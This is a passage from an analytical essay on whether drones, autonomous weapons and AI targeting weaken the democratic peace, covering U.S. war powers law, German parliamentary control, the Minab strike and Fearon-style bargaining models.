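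### Does the low-risk argument hold up?

The House committee report on the Resolution is the strongest evidence against this interpretation. According to the report, the drafters replaced "armed conflict" with "hostilities" because the new term was somewhat broader and could cover a confrontation in which nobody had yet fired. Koh answers that the report gave no clear direction on what either term meant. Even so, a word that can cover a confrontation without shots should also cover 15 lethal air strikes. Congress was also angry about the bombing of Cambodia, so it is unlikely to have meant to exempt bombing.

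The Federation of American Scientists noted that Obama administration officials acknowledged an "armed conflict" in Libya but denied that there were "hostilities". The Trump administration took the same position about its strikes on boats. The position is odd because "hostilities" is the broader term.

Critics such as FCNL, a Quaker lobby group, also note that earlier presidents reported strikes as hostilities in Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998, Yemen in 2016 and Syria in 2017 and 2018, although American forces were in little danger. This evidence is weaker than it looks because each operation was over within about a day, so the president gave up nothing by reporting it. The dispute arises only when a campaign is likely to last longer than the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit. Congress passed a resolution in 2019 that treated refuelling other countries' aircraft over Yemen as hostilities,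 and one in 2020 that treated the killing of an Iranian general by drone the same way. But Trump vetoed both, so they show only what majorities in Congress believed.

No court has settled the question, which leaves the president's own lawyers to decide how far the law limits him.

Dickinson argues that drones and private contractors together made these legal arguments possible. Many of the people who keep drones flying are contractors. Official military casualty figures leave contractors out, so a war can look less dangerous to Americans than it is.

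But presidents bypassed Congress long before armed drones existed. Ruhl (2026), in *Reasserting Congressional War Powers*, notes that President Truman fought the Korean War without authorisation, although it involved nearly two million American troops and more than 137,000 casualties. Ruhl thinks the War Powers Resolution has failed as a restraint and works mainly as a minimal reporting requirement.

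The war on Iran supports this view. American forces were plainly in danger, and the administration expressly acknowledged that hostilities had begun on 28 February. Presidents of both parties have usually avoided such acknowledgements, according to Brookings. Trump instead got round the sixty-day limit by writing to Congress on 1 May, as it ran out, that hostilities had "terminated" because there had been no exchange of fire since a ceasefire on 7 April, according to Axios' *Trump declares hostilities with Iran "terminated"* (2026). Democrats replied that the navy was still blockading Iran. The fighting later resumed, and only three Republican senators backed the war powers resolution that failed in November, CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate* (2026) reports.

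So danger to soldiers was not enough to make the deadline work, but it did make hostilities hard to deny. That helps because, as Just Security explains, members of Congress can use special fast procedures to force a vote on a resolution withdrawing forces from "hostilities". If a president's lawyers say there are no hostilities, they can also say that such a resolution has nothing to apply to. Opponents of a war without soldiers could then lose both the deadline and their easiest way to make colleagues vote on the war in public.

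### What the law would make of autonomous forces

The War Powers Resolution applies to "armed forces" in "hostilities". *Future War and the War Powers Resolution* (Jensen, 2014) argues that new weapons may satisfy neither term. Suppose an ally asks for help against insurgents, and the president sends 100 armed drones to an airfield in a neighbouring country, where pilots in Nevada control them remotely. No American enters the country where the fighting is. Or suppose the president installs autonomous sentry guns around the ally's government buildings. These weapons might kill many people, but the president could say he had sent equipment rather than forces.

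Cyber operations already raise this problem. The Stuxnet software, which press reports attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked almost 1,000 Iranian centrifuges for enriching uranium. Jensen observes that bombing the centrifuges would surely have raised the question of whether the War Powers Resolution applied, but that neither the president nor Congress seems to have thought it applied to Stuxnet.

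Jensen would extend the law to the armed forces' "supplies or capabilities", which would bring machines within it. Jensen would also extend it to violations of another country's sovereignty, as well as hostilities. That change would miss several important cases, because the boats were in international waters and the local government had asked for help in both of Jensen's examples. Whether the law covered those cases would still depend on the meaning of hostilities. A definition based on the force used, whoever is at risk, would cover them all. Congress could pass one, but the president could veto it.

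The low-risk argument would not help a president who attacked a well-armed democracy, because the attack would endanger American forces and so start the clock even under the 2025 reading. The argument mainly removes protection from people in weak states and people accused of belonging to criminal or terrorist groups.

Secret operations are more worrying. In 1954 the CIA organised the overthrow of Guatemala's elected president, Jacobo Árbenz, with local rebels and a few deniable aircraft. Congress never voted on it, and the usual datasets don't count it as a war between democracies because the fighting was small and the American part hidden. Cyber weapons and unmarked drones would make such operations easier to hide. Democracies could then use force against each other more often without these cases being counted as exceptions to the democratic peace.

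### Germany requires a vote first

Germany has one of the strictest systems of parliamentary control. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 7 May 2008* (2008) holds that the government needs the approval of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, when there is a concrete expectation that German soldiers will be involved in armed conflict. The case concerned German crew members on NATO surveillance aircraft over Turkey in 2003, who were not sent to fire weapons.

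The American time limit starts after the fighting does, while a German government normally needs parliament's approval before it sends troops. The German court can also review the government's judgement in full, so the executive can't settle what the rule means on its own. According to the Bundestag's research service, the requirement applies even when NATO calls on its members to defend an ally, though parliament would then find it politically difficult to refuse.

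Yet the German rule also refers to soldiers. In a 2015 judgment, the Federal Constitutional Court explained that their involvement in fighting must be immediately foreseeable, and that one sign of this is that they have weapons and permission to use them. The test is whether soldiers are involved, not whether they are in danger. A pilot who fires a missile from a base in Germany is arguably involved in armed conflict, even if he is safe. An autonomous weapon that a small crew sets up and leaves behind would be a harder case.

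German politicians partly anticipated the problem. According to Overt Defense (2022), when they agreed to arm the country's drones in 2022, they required parliament to explicitly approve the use of armed drones in each deployment and operators to be stationed in the area of operations. Stationing operators there gives up some of the safety that makes drones attractive, but it keeps German soldiers close to the fighting, where the constitutional rule clearly applies.

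Parliament can also use its control of money. In February 2026 the Bundestag's budget committee approved the purchase of combat drones but capped the contracts at €1 billion each, and any order beyond the cap needs a new vote, according to Security.Table's *Bundestag's Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026). A budget vote takes place whether or not soldiers are at risk, but while it controls how many weapons the government has, it does little to control where the government sends them.

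Parliaments in Denmark, Ireland, Sweden and several other countries can also veto deployments. Britain and France don't legally require a vote beforehand, and they too have stayed at peace with other democracies. A parliamentary veto therefore can't be necessary for that peace, although it may have prevented some wars against non-democracies.

### Who can check a target that software proposed?

The decision to authorise a war needs oversight, and so does what the armed forces do in it, including how they choose targets. Militaries increasingly use decision-support systems, which propose targets or courses of action to the people who formally decide.

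The law professor Ashley Deeks uses the term "double black box" for secret national security programmes that rely on opaque software. Outsiders can't see what the government is doing, and even insiders may not know why the software produced a particular result. Legislatures usually deal with secrecy by letting a few members question officials in private, which works if the officials can explain their decisions. But if an officer approved a target because the software rated it highly, even a committee with every security clearance may learn little more than the rating. The engineers who could examine the software may not be allowed to see the data.

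Democracies seem to handle AI targeting systems differently. Official statements and press coverage of Project Maven, the Pentagon's main AI targeting programme, emphasise procedures and human review. Investigative reporters allege that Israel put speed first, scrutinised targets less and accepted more mistakes. If both accounts are right, how carefully people check the software depends heavily on the intensity of the war and the habits of the institution, not only on the software. But the comparison is lopsided, because the favourable account of American practice comes partly from the American government, while the account of Israeli practice comes from journalists looking for failures.

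The Iran war put the American procedures under much greater strain. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, published by Newsweek in November 2026, reports that Maven helped American forces to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. If two people had spent an hour checking each target, the work would have taken 2,000 hours, or an eight-hour shift for 250 people. A large military could manage this, and planners can check many targets before a war begins. But a check made months earlier relies on information that may be out of date by the time of the strike.

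One strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir, which supplies Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven was reportedly running Anthropic's model Claude. In June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision but that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported.

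These statements could all be true. Software can work as its makers intended and still pass on an old record that describes a school as something else. A person can make the final decision but have no time, or no reason, to question what is on the screen. Armies bombed the wrong buildings because they relied on old maps long before they used AI, so the deaths at Minab don't by themselves show that software made such errors more likely. An independent investigator would need to know what the system displayed, who saw the warnings and how long the review took to determine whether it did. By late November, almost nine months into the war, the Pentagon had not published its findings.

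### Could AI make oversight easier?

A targeting system could automatically record the images it used and their dates, the alternatives it ranked lower, the name of the officer who approved the strike and how many seconds the officer spent on it. Investigators of older wars had to rely on memories and on paperwork that people could falsify. With good logs, a legislature could also look for patterns across thousands of strikes, such as whether officers ever reject the software's proposals. If they approve 999 out of 1,000 within a few seconds each, their approval is probably a formality.

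I find this the most convincing part of the case that AI could aid democratic control, but it depends on who can read the logs. The armed forces own and can classify them. Minab shows that a record does little for the public if the government can withhold it. A legislature would need to pass a law requiring the armed forces to hand over the logs by a deadline, and employ people who can understand them.

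Legislatures can also require human control directly. Germany's conditions for armed drones show that politicians can impose rules before a weapon enters service, when they have the most influence. In the United States, the Defense Department can rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons, which dates from 2012, without asking Congress. A statute would be harder to remove, but it would have to define control carefully enough that an officer pressing a button every few seconds would not satisfy it.

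The companies that make the software are a newer source of restraint. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The administration ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models. Within a day OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon that it said contained similar limits. A company's refusal can delay a government but can't stop one that has other suppliers. A government can also run models with downloadable weights without anyone's permission.

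A supplier also has to know what its product is doing. Anthropic could refuse a whole category of use in a contract, but if its chief executive couldn't find out whether Claude had contributed to the strike on Minab, the company could not object to particular targets. Giving suppliers more access would help but create another problem, because nobody elects them. People who welcome a company's refusal to help with autonomous weapons might feel differently if it refused to help defend an ally that their parliament had voted to support.

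Legislators and voters learned from the February dispute which uses of AI the Pentagon wanted to keep open, when there was still time to pass laws about them. That may have mattered more than anything the dispute prevented. In Baum and Potter's theory, opposition parties warn the public, but they can only do so if somebody with inside knowledge speaks first. When machines replace soldiers, fewer people in uniform will have that knowledge, and more of the people who have it will work for contractors.

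## Openness, believable threats and wars without soldiers

According to the informational account of the democratic peace, states often go to war because they misjudge one another. Democracies seldom fight each other, on this account, because they conduct their politics in public and so are harder to misjudge. For example, an opposition that warns voters about a planned war also shows foreign governments how much support the leader has for it. This explanation doesn't require democratic leaders to be more peaceful than dictators.

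This would explain why the peace holds between democracies in particular. A dictator can follow a democracy's newspapers and parliamentary debates, but the democracy has to guess what the dictator wants, so it can still make a bad mistake.

### Why states fight when both would do better to settle

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon asks why states ever fight when war harms both sides and they could agree on a settlement beforehand. Suppose A and B claim the same territory, and A would have a 60 per cent chance of winning all of it in a war. Each side's losses from fighting would be worth 20 per cent of the territory.

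If they fight, A can expect 60 per cent minus losses of 20, which leaves 40. B can expect 40 minus 20, which leaves 20. A therefore prefers any deal that gives it more than 40 per cent, and B prefers any deal that gives it more than 20. Both are better off with any division that gives A between 40 and 80 per cent than with war. These divisions are the bargaining range.

Now suppose that A replaces its soldiers with machines, and its losses fall from 20 per cent to 2. A can now expect 58 per cent from fighting, so the range shrinks to between 58 and 80. Both sides still prefer many deals to war, so lower losses don't cause war by themselves. But if the two states had been sharing the territory equally, A would no longer accept that split, and B would have to give up some land to keep the peace.

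The model measures losses against the value of winning. As Fearon points out, two states with little to gain from beating each other therefore face high losses relative to that value, even if a war would do little damage. If machines cut A's losses to a tenth, but the territory is also worth a tenth as much to A, its losses are still 20 per cent of the territory's value. Two democracies that want little from each other would keep a wide bargaining range even with fully automated armies.

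### Cheap wars leave less room for mistakes

Governments may disagree about who would win. When each side would lose 20 per cent by fighting, the bargaining range is 40 points wide, and their estimates of A's chances can differ by almost 40 points and still leave room for a deal. If both sides automate and would each lose only 2 per cent, the range is 4 points wide. If A puts its chance of winning at 65 per cent and B puts A's chance at 60, A will accept nothing below 63 per cent of the territory and B will concede nothing above 62, so a disagreement of five points is enough for war.

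Governments may also misjudge how willing the other side is to fight. In another version of Fearon's model, A makes a demand and B must accept it or go to war. A larger demand gains A more if B accepts, but makes B more likely to fight. A knows only the range within which B's losses from war would fall, and considers every value in that range equally likely. Fearon's equations then give A's best demand and the resulting risk of war.

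| A's losses | B's possible losses | Share A demands | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 to 40% | 70% | 25% |
| 2% | 0 to 40% | 79% | 47.5% |
| 2% | 0 to 4% | 61% | 25% |

When only A automates, it gambles on a bigger demand and the risk of war nearly doubles. When B also automates, cutting its possible losses to a tenth too, the risk returns to 25 per cent. The danger from this kind of mistake therefore arises when one side has much less to lose than the other. For two democracies with similar machines, disagreement about whose machines were better would be a greater danger.

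A could ask B whether it would fight, but B has a reason to say yes even if it would not. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister sincerely told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. But German leaders knew that a Russia unwilling to fight would have said the same, and three days earlier their foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

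A signal is believable only if it involves a sacrifice or risk that a bluffer would not accept. Fearon lists five common ways for a government to send such a signal: building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops in a foreign country, and making a public statement that would hurt it politically to go back on. Replacing soldiers with machines weakens some of these signals. Stationing a brigade on an ally's border shows that a government will risk its soldiers' lives, while storing drones there shows only that it can afford them. Public statements don't depend on soldiers, and they should suit democracies best.

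### Audience costs and a public opposition

An audience cost is the political damage a leader suffers at home for making a threat and then backing down. Suppose a president would lose 10 points of approval by going to war and none by giving way without having made a threat. If voters don't mind broken threats, he can threaten war and then back down without losing approval, so his opponent has little reason to believe him. If he would lose 15 points by backing down after a threat, he would rather fight than back down. A president who would lose 30 points by going to war could still bluff, but he would lose 15 points if the bluff failed.

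*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models confrontations in which the domestic political penalty for backing down grows the longer the public confrontation lasts. In the model, the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down. Fearon suggested that democracies can therefore signal their intentions more clearly than autocracies, and that two democracies may have less reason to fear each other's military preparations.

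It isn't obvious why voters would punish a bluff, since bluffing is sometimes sensible. Schultz (1999) raises this problem in *Do Democratic Institutions Constrain or Inform* and puts more weight on opposition parties. A government can't easily hide weak support for a war when its rivals gain votes by opposing the war. If those rivals back the government, foreigners can infer that the threat is serious, because an opposition has no interest in helping the government bluff.

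Schultz also tested this idea against the older one that voters hold leaders back. Other states should resist democracies more often if they doubt that democratic leaders are willing to fight, but less often if those leaders bluff less. In disputes between 1816 and 1980, excluding those during the world wars, he found less resistance to democracies. In one typical dispute between two minor powers, the target had a 43 per cent chance of responding with military threats or force when a non-democracy had started the dispute, and a 34 per cent chance when a democracy had. Becoming a major power would have helped the state that started the dispute about as much as becoming a democracy.

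The result counts against a simple theory of restraint, but the difference was statistically significant only when disputes from the world wars were left out. Democracies may also target states that are likely to give in, a possibility that Schultz could rule out only tentatively. Even if openness caused the whole fall from 43 to 34 per cent, that modest effect seems too small to explain the near-total absence of war between democracies.

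### Do democracies really make more believable threats?

In 2012 the political scientists Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser argued that this evidence came from the wrong data, because many militarised disputes involve no attempt to coerce anyone. If a navy seizes a fishing boat and the boat's government sends no warship, the dataset records a target that didn't respond, although nobody made a threat or gave in to one. Using data better suited to the question, they found that threats by democracies were no more successful than threats by other states. Schultz had noticed that in about 27 per cent of his cases the state that started the dispute demanded no change, and dropping those cases did not affect his result. This only partly answers the objection, because a target that takes no military action may still refuse the demand.

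Jessica Weeks had already challenged the comparison in 2008 by asking which autocracies democracies were being compared with. Even without elections, a leader faces an audience if people around him can remove him, dislike seeing him back down, and are visible to foreigners. Soviet officials removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 after securing the support of the secret police and the party leadership, and Western newspapers had been reporting on his political troubles for years.

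Weeks sorted the disputes of 1946 to 1999 by the type of regime that started them. The estimated chance that the target would resist was about 27 per cent for stable democracies, and about the same for one-party states and for monarchies in which the extended family shares power. It rose to 44 per cent for new democracies and 48 per cent for dictators who personally controlled appointments and the security services. These figures suggest that a threat is more believable when a stable group can punish the leader who makes it. However, Weeks measured resistance in much the same way as Schultz, so Downes and Sechser's objection applies to both.

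Researchers also disagree about whether leaders face audience costs at all, and *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* describes a further dispute about how to test for them. Leaders who expect to be punished for an empty threat will avoid making one, so historians rarely see the punishment. In survey experiments, Michael Tomz found that Americans think worse of a president who threatens and backs down than of one who stays out from the start. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard studied real crises instead and found that audience costs played a secondary part in a few, where the public had been hawkish before any threat.

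If believable threats were enough to keep the peace, stable democracies should seldom have fought one-party states. But the United States fought Communist one-party governments in Korea and Vietnam. I think Schultz's version holds up better against these objections than Fearon's, because a one-party state may have an audience but has no legal opposition to confirm or contradict its leader. Openness still looks like one of several contributors to the peace.

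### Gartzke's *Blood and robots*

Wars also give each side information about the other. As two armies fight, each learns how strong the other is and how much loss it will accept, until both can agree on how the rest of the war would go. Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, asks what happens to this process when machines do the fighting. He compares robot warfare with an episode of *Star Trek* in which two planets fight by computer simulation, and citizens whom the computer counts as dead report to be killed. That would show how much each planet was willing to suffer but nothing about its real weapons. A battle between robots shows whose machines are better but reveals little about resolve, because neither side has risked what it values most.

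Gartzke first considers a war in which only one side has robots. That side's leaders need less political support to start fighting, so they use force more often and over smaller issues. Their choice of weapon also suggests that they may not care much about the outcome. The weaker side can't win by destroying machines, because its enemy will replace them, and it finds few soldiers to attack. It therefore avoids decisive battles, drags out the war and looks for human targets elsewhere, among leaders, supply lines, allies and eventually civilians. Gartzke cites Somalia as a precedent, where the deaths of 18 American soldiers led President Clinton to withdraw.

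In Gartzke's second case, both sides have robots, and one robot army destroys the other. The losing government can build more robots instead of giving in. More than five weeks of bombing in 1991 wrecked Saddam Hussein's palaces but, as he notes, didn't make Saddam leave Kuwait. To make the victory last, the winner may attack factories. If the loser still refuses to give in, the winner can only resort to harming people, and by then most of the people it can reach are civilians. Britain and the United States went into the Second World War hoping that bombers would spare them the slaughter of the trenches. Their bomber crews couldn't hit precise targets, and both countries ended up bombing cities.

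Gartzke therefore expects more frequent fighting, fewer clear results and a stronger temptation to kill civilians. Rivals might skirmish with drones almost continuously, each hoping the other will back down before the fighting escalates. He adds that cheap ground robots could make occupying hostile territory practical again. Occupation has always needed many soldiers, and he thinks this need helped end the colonial empires.

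Gartzke offers a theory and two scenarios but no statistical test, and his prediction about the frequency of conflict is less firm than it sounds. He writes that automation should mainly relocate conflict. He expects some weak states to give way because they can't hurt a robot army and won't attack civilians, while strong states use force in places they once considered not worth a soldier's life.

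The prediction about civilians assumes that killing them makes a democracy give in, or that desperate governments will think it does. The American withdrawal from Somalia is weak evidence for this, because the Americans killed there were soldiers on a mission few voters cared about. After al Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people in September 2001, most of them civilians, the United States invaded Afghanistan and stayed for twenty years.

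Whether two democracies would avoid a robot war depends a good deal on whether their leaders expect it to stay bloodless. If they agree with Gartzke that a serious dispute would spread from the machines to the cities, they have almost as much reason to avoid the first clash as they do today. The risk is greater if they think they can send in the machines, see who wins and stop there.

### What the war in Ukraine adds

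The fighting in Ukraine fits Gartzke's predictions better than his reasons for them. Both armies used drones on an enormous scale, the front hardly moved for long periods, and Russia attacked Ukrainian cities and power stations with drones year after year. In May 2025 a United Nations commission of inquiry concluded that Russian drone operators had hunted civilians in the Kherson region, and that the killings were crimes against humanity.

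But Gartzke expected attacks on civilians because there would be so few soldiers left to attack. In Ukraine, hundreds of thousands of soldiers were within reach, and drones killed large numbers of them. A simpler explanation is that cheap, long-range drones made civilians easier to hit, and that Russia had been willing to bomb them anyway. The explanation for indecisive wars doesn't fit Ukraine well either, because both sides had already shown how much they would bear by losing soldiers, and they still went on fighting.

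Fearon's other main cause of war, a state's inability to commit itself to a deal, may explain this better. If Ukraine expects Russia to rearm and attack again, a ceasefire on reasonable terms may be worth little to Ukraine, however well each side understands the other. Open politics doesn't solve this problem directly, and neither would better intelligence.

### Shooting down a machine

Skirmishes between machines might give leaders a way to respond to a provocation without killing anyone, rather than escalating as Gartzke worries. Lin-Greenberg tested this with national security professionals in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). As he explains in War on the Rocks, groups played nearly identical games in which another state shot down one of their aircraft. Some groups were told they had lost a drone, and others an aircraft with people aboard.

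In Erik Lin-Greenberg's wargames, no team that had lost a drone proposed a retaliatory strike, while every team that had lost a crewed aircraft chose to retaliate, according to *The Remote Revolution*, Boston University's report of a talk on his book. In Space Daily, he describes drones as adding "new rungs on the escalation ladder", since they let a government do something more forceful than protest and less dangerous than sending a pilot.

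A real case suggests the same. In June 2019, when relations were already very bad, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large, expensive surveillance drone. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) attributes the absence of a wider war to nobody being aboard. President Trump said at the time that he had called off a strike because the expected deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Calling off the strike avoided a war that summer but did not settle the quarrel, and less than seven years later the United States and Israel attacked Iran.

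When about twenty Russian drones flew into Poland in September 2025, NATO aircraft shot some down and Poland called for consultations with its allies, but NATO did not strike Russia. The fact that the drones had no pilots was only one reason for caution, because NATO governments also had to consider Russia's nuclear weapons.

In *Game of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg argues that drones make confrontations more frequent but less intense. The shootdown games test only whether confrontations are less intense. The overall effect on the likelihood of war depends on the size of both changes. If ten confrontations between crewed aircraft each have an 8 per cent chance of leading to war, the expected number of wars is 0.8. If drones cut the chance to 2 per cent but raise the number of confrontations to thirty, the expected number falls to 0.6, but with fifty confrontations it rises to 1. Over time, governments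 may also learn that they can shoot down drones without punishment, and so do it more often.

The games also support Gartzke's point about resolve. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019) reports that some players, given a choice between a B-2 bomber and an uncrewed version, picked the crewed one because it showed "skin in the game". Many teams asked for both, using the crew to signal resolve and the drone to signal capability. If leaders think like these players, they will keep putting people in danger when they most want an opponent to believe them, even when good machines are available. But nobody knows whether Chinese or Russian officers would read the signals the same way, and a president facing an election may react differently from a professional in a game.

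Between democracies, this probably matters most for disputes well short of war. British and Icelandic ships rammed each other in the "cod wars" over fishing rights between 1958 and 1976. With uncrewed patrol boats, both sides might have rammed more freely, but with less risk of a death that neither government could ignore. That would mean more militarised disputes between democracies, perhaps without a greater risk of war.

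### Could AI make autocracies as readable as democracies?

AI can sort through satellite pictures, shipping records, government contracts and social media far faster than human analysts. If states could see each other's military preparations clearly, they would disagree less about who would win a war. It would also matter less whether a rival had a free press, since an autocracy's tanks are as visible from space as a democracy's.

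The months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 show the limits of this kind of openness. Anyone could follow the military build-up in commercial satellite images and in videos that Russians posted online. Several European governments still doubted that President Putin would attack, since they could see what he was able to do but not what he had decided. Fearon wrote that he knew of no clear case in which an opponent's firmness in a crisis made leaders think their own side was less likely to win a war, although they often revised their opinion of how willing the opponent was to fight. If that is typical, leaders in a crisis mostly lack information about the opponent's willingness to fight, which satellite images can't show.

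AI helps outsiders judge a state's willingness to fight mainly where people discuss it in public. A small foreign ministry could never read every committee hearing and regional newspaper in a dozen languages, but it can now have software translate and summarise them overnight. This makes democracies' intentions easier to judge, including for autocracies. One-party states may also become somewhat easier to judge, if software that tracks promotions and purges helps outsiders work out whether a leader could lose his job. AI will help least with a dictator who decides alone and tells few people.

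So AI could give pairs of states that include an autocracy some of the benefits of openness, mainly by reducing mistakes about military strength. That would narrow the gap in peacefulness between democratic pairs and other pairs by making the others safer, without making democratic pairs less peaceful.

The gap could also close because foreign governments find it harder to judge what a democracy intends. Schultz's mechanism depends on an opposition that knows what the government is planning, and operations without soldiers are easier to hide from the opposition. Fabricated videos and fake protest movements could also make foreign governments unsure whether dissent or support for a war is real. They might then back down from a bluff because they took real dissent for fake, or ignore a serious threat because they thought real support was staged.

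Military strength may become harder to see. An armoured division takes years to build and shows up in photographs, but a software update can change overnight how well thousands of drones find their targets, and the drones look the same afterwards. The owner could prove the improvement by demonstrating the new software, but a rival who saw it work would start looking for a way to defeat it. Democracies keep such secrets too, so two of them could follow each other's parliamentary debates closely and still be badly wrong about which would win a war.

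## Shared values and seeing another state as a democracy

According to the normative account of the democratic peace, two democracies can be badly wrong about each other's strength and still stay at peace, because neither wants to attack the other. People in a democracy are used to settling disputes by bargaining, voting and going to court. Bruce Russett, who developed this account in the early 1990s, argued that they carry these habits into dealings with states they expect to behave in the same way, but drop the habits when they face a dictator, since a government that rules its own people by force may see an offer of compromise as weakness. Thomas Risse-Kappen added that democracies partly create their own friends and enemies, because they infer a foreign government's intentions from how it governs at home.

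This mechanism concerns pairs of states, so it explains without further assumptions why democracies still fight autocracies. It also doesn't depend on soldiers dying. Someone who thinks it wrong to bomb a country that freely chose its government has the same reason to object if the bomber has no pilot. But it does depend on what people believe about the other country, and those beliefs can be mistaken.

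### Owen's liberals and their leaders

Rosato's objection to the normative account was that democracies stop respecting each other when their interests clash. Owen (1994), in *How Liberalism Produces Democratic Peace*, had already offered a version that allows for such clashes. He studied twelve crises in which the United States came close to war or entered one between the 1790s and 1917. Neither norms nor institutions explained the outcomes alone. Legislatures and voters were often keener on war than the leaders they were supposed to restrain. His theory therefore combines the two:

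1. Liberals believe that people everywhere want safety and prosperity, and that a government answerable to its citizens will pursue those aims. They trust states they regard as liberal democracies and suspect the rest.
2. Most citizens ignore foreign policy in ordinary times, so a leader who cares more about power than about freedom can start a quarrel with another democracy.
3. Once war threatens, citizens pay attention. Liberal politicians and journalists campaign against fighting a fellow democracy, and the leader finds that he can't rally the public and may lose the next election.

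Two crises between the United States and Spain illustrate the theory. In 1873 Spanish forces captured the *Virginius*, a ship carrying arms to rebels in Cuba, and executed dozens of the people aboard. Spain was a republic that year, and many Americans, including the secretary of state, argued for peace on those grounds. In 1898 Spain was a monarchy again, hardly any American thought it a democracy, and the two countries went to war over Cuba. But the American navy was also far stronger in 1898 than in 1873, which would have made war more attractive whatever Americans thought of Spain's government.

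In Owen's theory, the democratic peace protects a state only if liberals in the other country believe it is a democracy. He uses this to explain several apparent exceptions. In 1812 most Americans thought Britain undemocratic because it had a king. In 1861 slavery kept liberals in the North from seeing the Confederacy as a liberal democracy. In 1923 the French cared less about Germany's new liberal constitution than about the Germans living under it, who had recently fought France and were failing to pay reparations.

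If peace depends on whether states see each other as democracies, the theory is harder to refute, because a defender can explain almost any war between democracies by saying that one didn't see the other as a democracy. A fair test has to establish how people saw the other state before the quarrel began.

### Would voters strike a democracy?

Survey experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter decides what people believe about the target. Tomz and Weeks (2013), in *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, asked people in the United States and Britain whether they would support a military strike to stop an unnamed country that was close to building a nuclear weapon. Some participants, chosen at random, read that the country was a democracy, and others read that it was not. Support was about 11 percentage points lower in the United States and 13 points lower in Britain when the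 target was a democracy.

The researchers also asked respondents how threatening the country seemed, what a strike would cost, whether it would succeed and whether it would be immoral. They then estimated how much of the fall in support each of these beliefs accounted for. For example, if describing the country as a democracy lowers the share of people who feel threatened by 10 points, and people who feel threatened are 40 points more likely to support a strike, then threat accounts for 4 points of the fall. In the actual data, describing the country as a democracy reduced support mainly by making the country seem less threatening and a strike seem more immoral. Expectations of cost or failure mattered little.

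These estimates are less secure than the overall effect, because the researchers randomly assigned the country's regime but could not assign people's feelings about it. People who dislike a strike for some other reason may say afterwards that the country didn't threaten them. The result is still encouraging for a world of automated armies, because a strike on nuclear sites needs no invasion and puts few soldiers at risk, yet many people were less willing to strike a democracy. This suggests that voters spare democracies at least partly for reasons other than the danger of war. But the experiment did not vary the danger to soldiers, so it can't show that the reluctance would be as strong if no soldiers were at risk.

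Researchers repeated the experiment in early 2023 in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States, with about 3,000 people in each country. Pooling all seven countries, they again found less support for attacking a democracy, but the effect was about half as large as in the original experiment. The evidence from Nigeria was weak, and there was no effect in India. Indian participants also expressed the least support for democratic norms, and across the whole sample, people with weaker democratic norms distinguished less between democratic and non-democratic targets. India's long conflict with Pakistan, which has been a democracy for parts of its history, may also have led Indians to expect little from another country's elections.

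Brian Rathbun, Christopher Parker and Caleb Pomeroy argued in 2025 that Americans who read the word "democracy" picture a mostly white country, and that race explains their reluctance to attack it. Tomz and Weeks (2025) reanalysed their data in *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War*. Describing the country as a democracy lowered support for a strike by 0.31 on the survey's scale when the survey gave no information about race, and by 0.25 when it specified the population as mostly white or mostly non-white. Chance could easily produce the difference between these effects. People were not significantly more willing to attack a mostly non-white country than a mostly white one. An earlier survey asked participants to guess whether the country was mostly white. Only 16 per cent thought this was likely for the democracy, compared with 6 per cent for the non-democracy.

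Tomz and Weeks were defending their own finding, and one result is partly consistent with their critics' view. In a second, larger survey, the effect of democracy shrank when the country was mostly non-white, and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Race may therefore affect how reluctant people are to attack a democracy, but it is unlikely to be the whole reason for their reluctance.

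### The same reluctance in China

If shared democratic values make people less willing to attack a democracy, people in an autocracy shouldn't show the same reluctance. Bell and Quek (2018), in *Authoritarian Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, gave a large sample of people in China nearly the same scenario. A country with conventional forces half as strong as China's would have a nuclear bomb within six months and had refused every request to stop developing it. Support for joining an attack was 38.8 per cent if the country was not a democracy and 32.9 per cent if it was. This 5.9-point gap is smaller than in the original American and British experiments, but about the size one would expect from the later replications.

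Bell and Quek conclude that political scientists need to rethink how public opinion contributes to the democratic peace. One way is to drop the idea that the values must be shared. Perhaps people nearly everywhere think democracies are less dangerous, or think it is worse to attack them, but only elected leaders have to heed that opinion. Public opinion would then keep democracies from attacking each other but would not stop autocracies from attacking them. This fits the record described earlier, in which undemocratic states started more confrontations with democracies than with one another. It also fits Owen's theory, in which liberal beliefs need elections and free speech to affect policy.

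Alternatively, Chinese respondents may have felt they had something in common with a democratic target, since their government calls its own system a democracy. Bell and Quek checked whether people with more exposure to the West, who might understand the word differently, answered differently. The gap was 5.8 points among people who spoke a foreign language and 6.9 among those interested in international news, but only 1.2 among those who had been abroad in the past year. These results are too mixed to show what respondents had in mind. In another experiment in China, which also told people whether the United Nations had approved the use of force, respondents did not distinguish between democracies and other states. UN approval mattered more than whether the target was a democracy, both there and in Brazil.

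### Oren and the case of Imperial Germany

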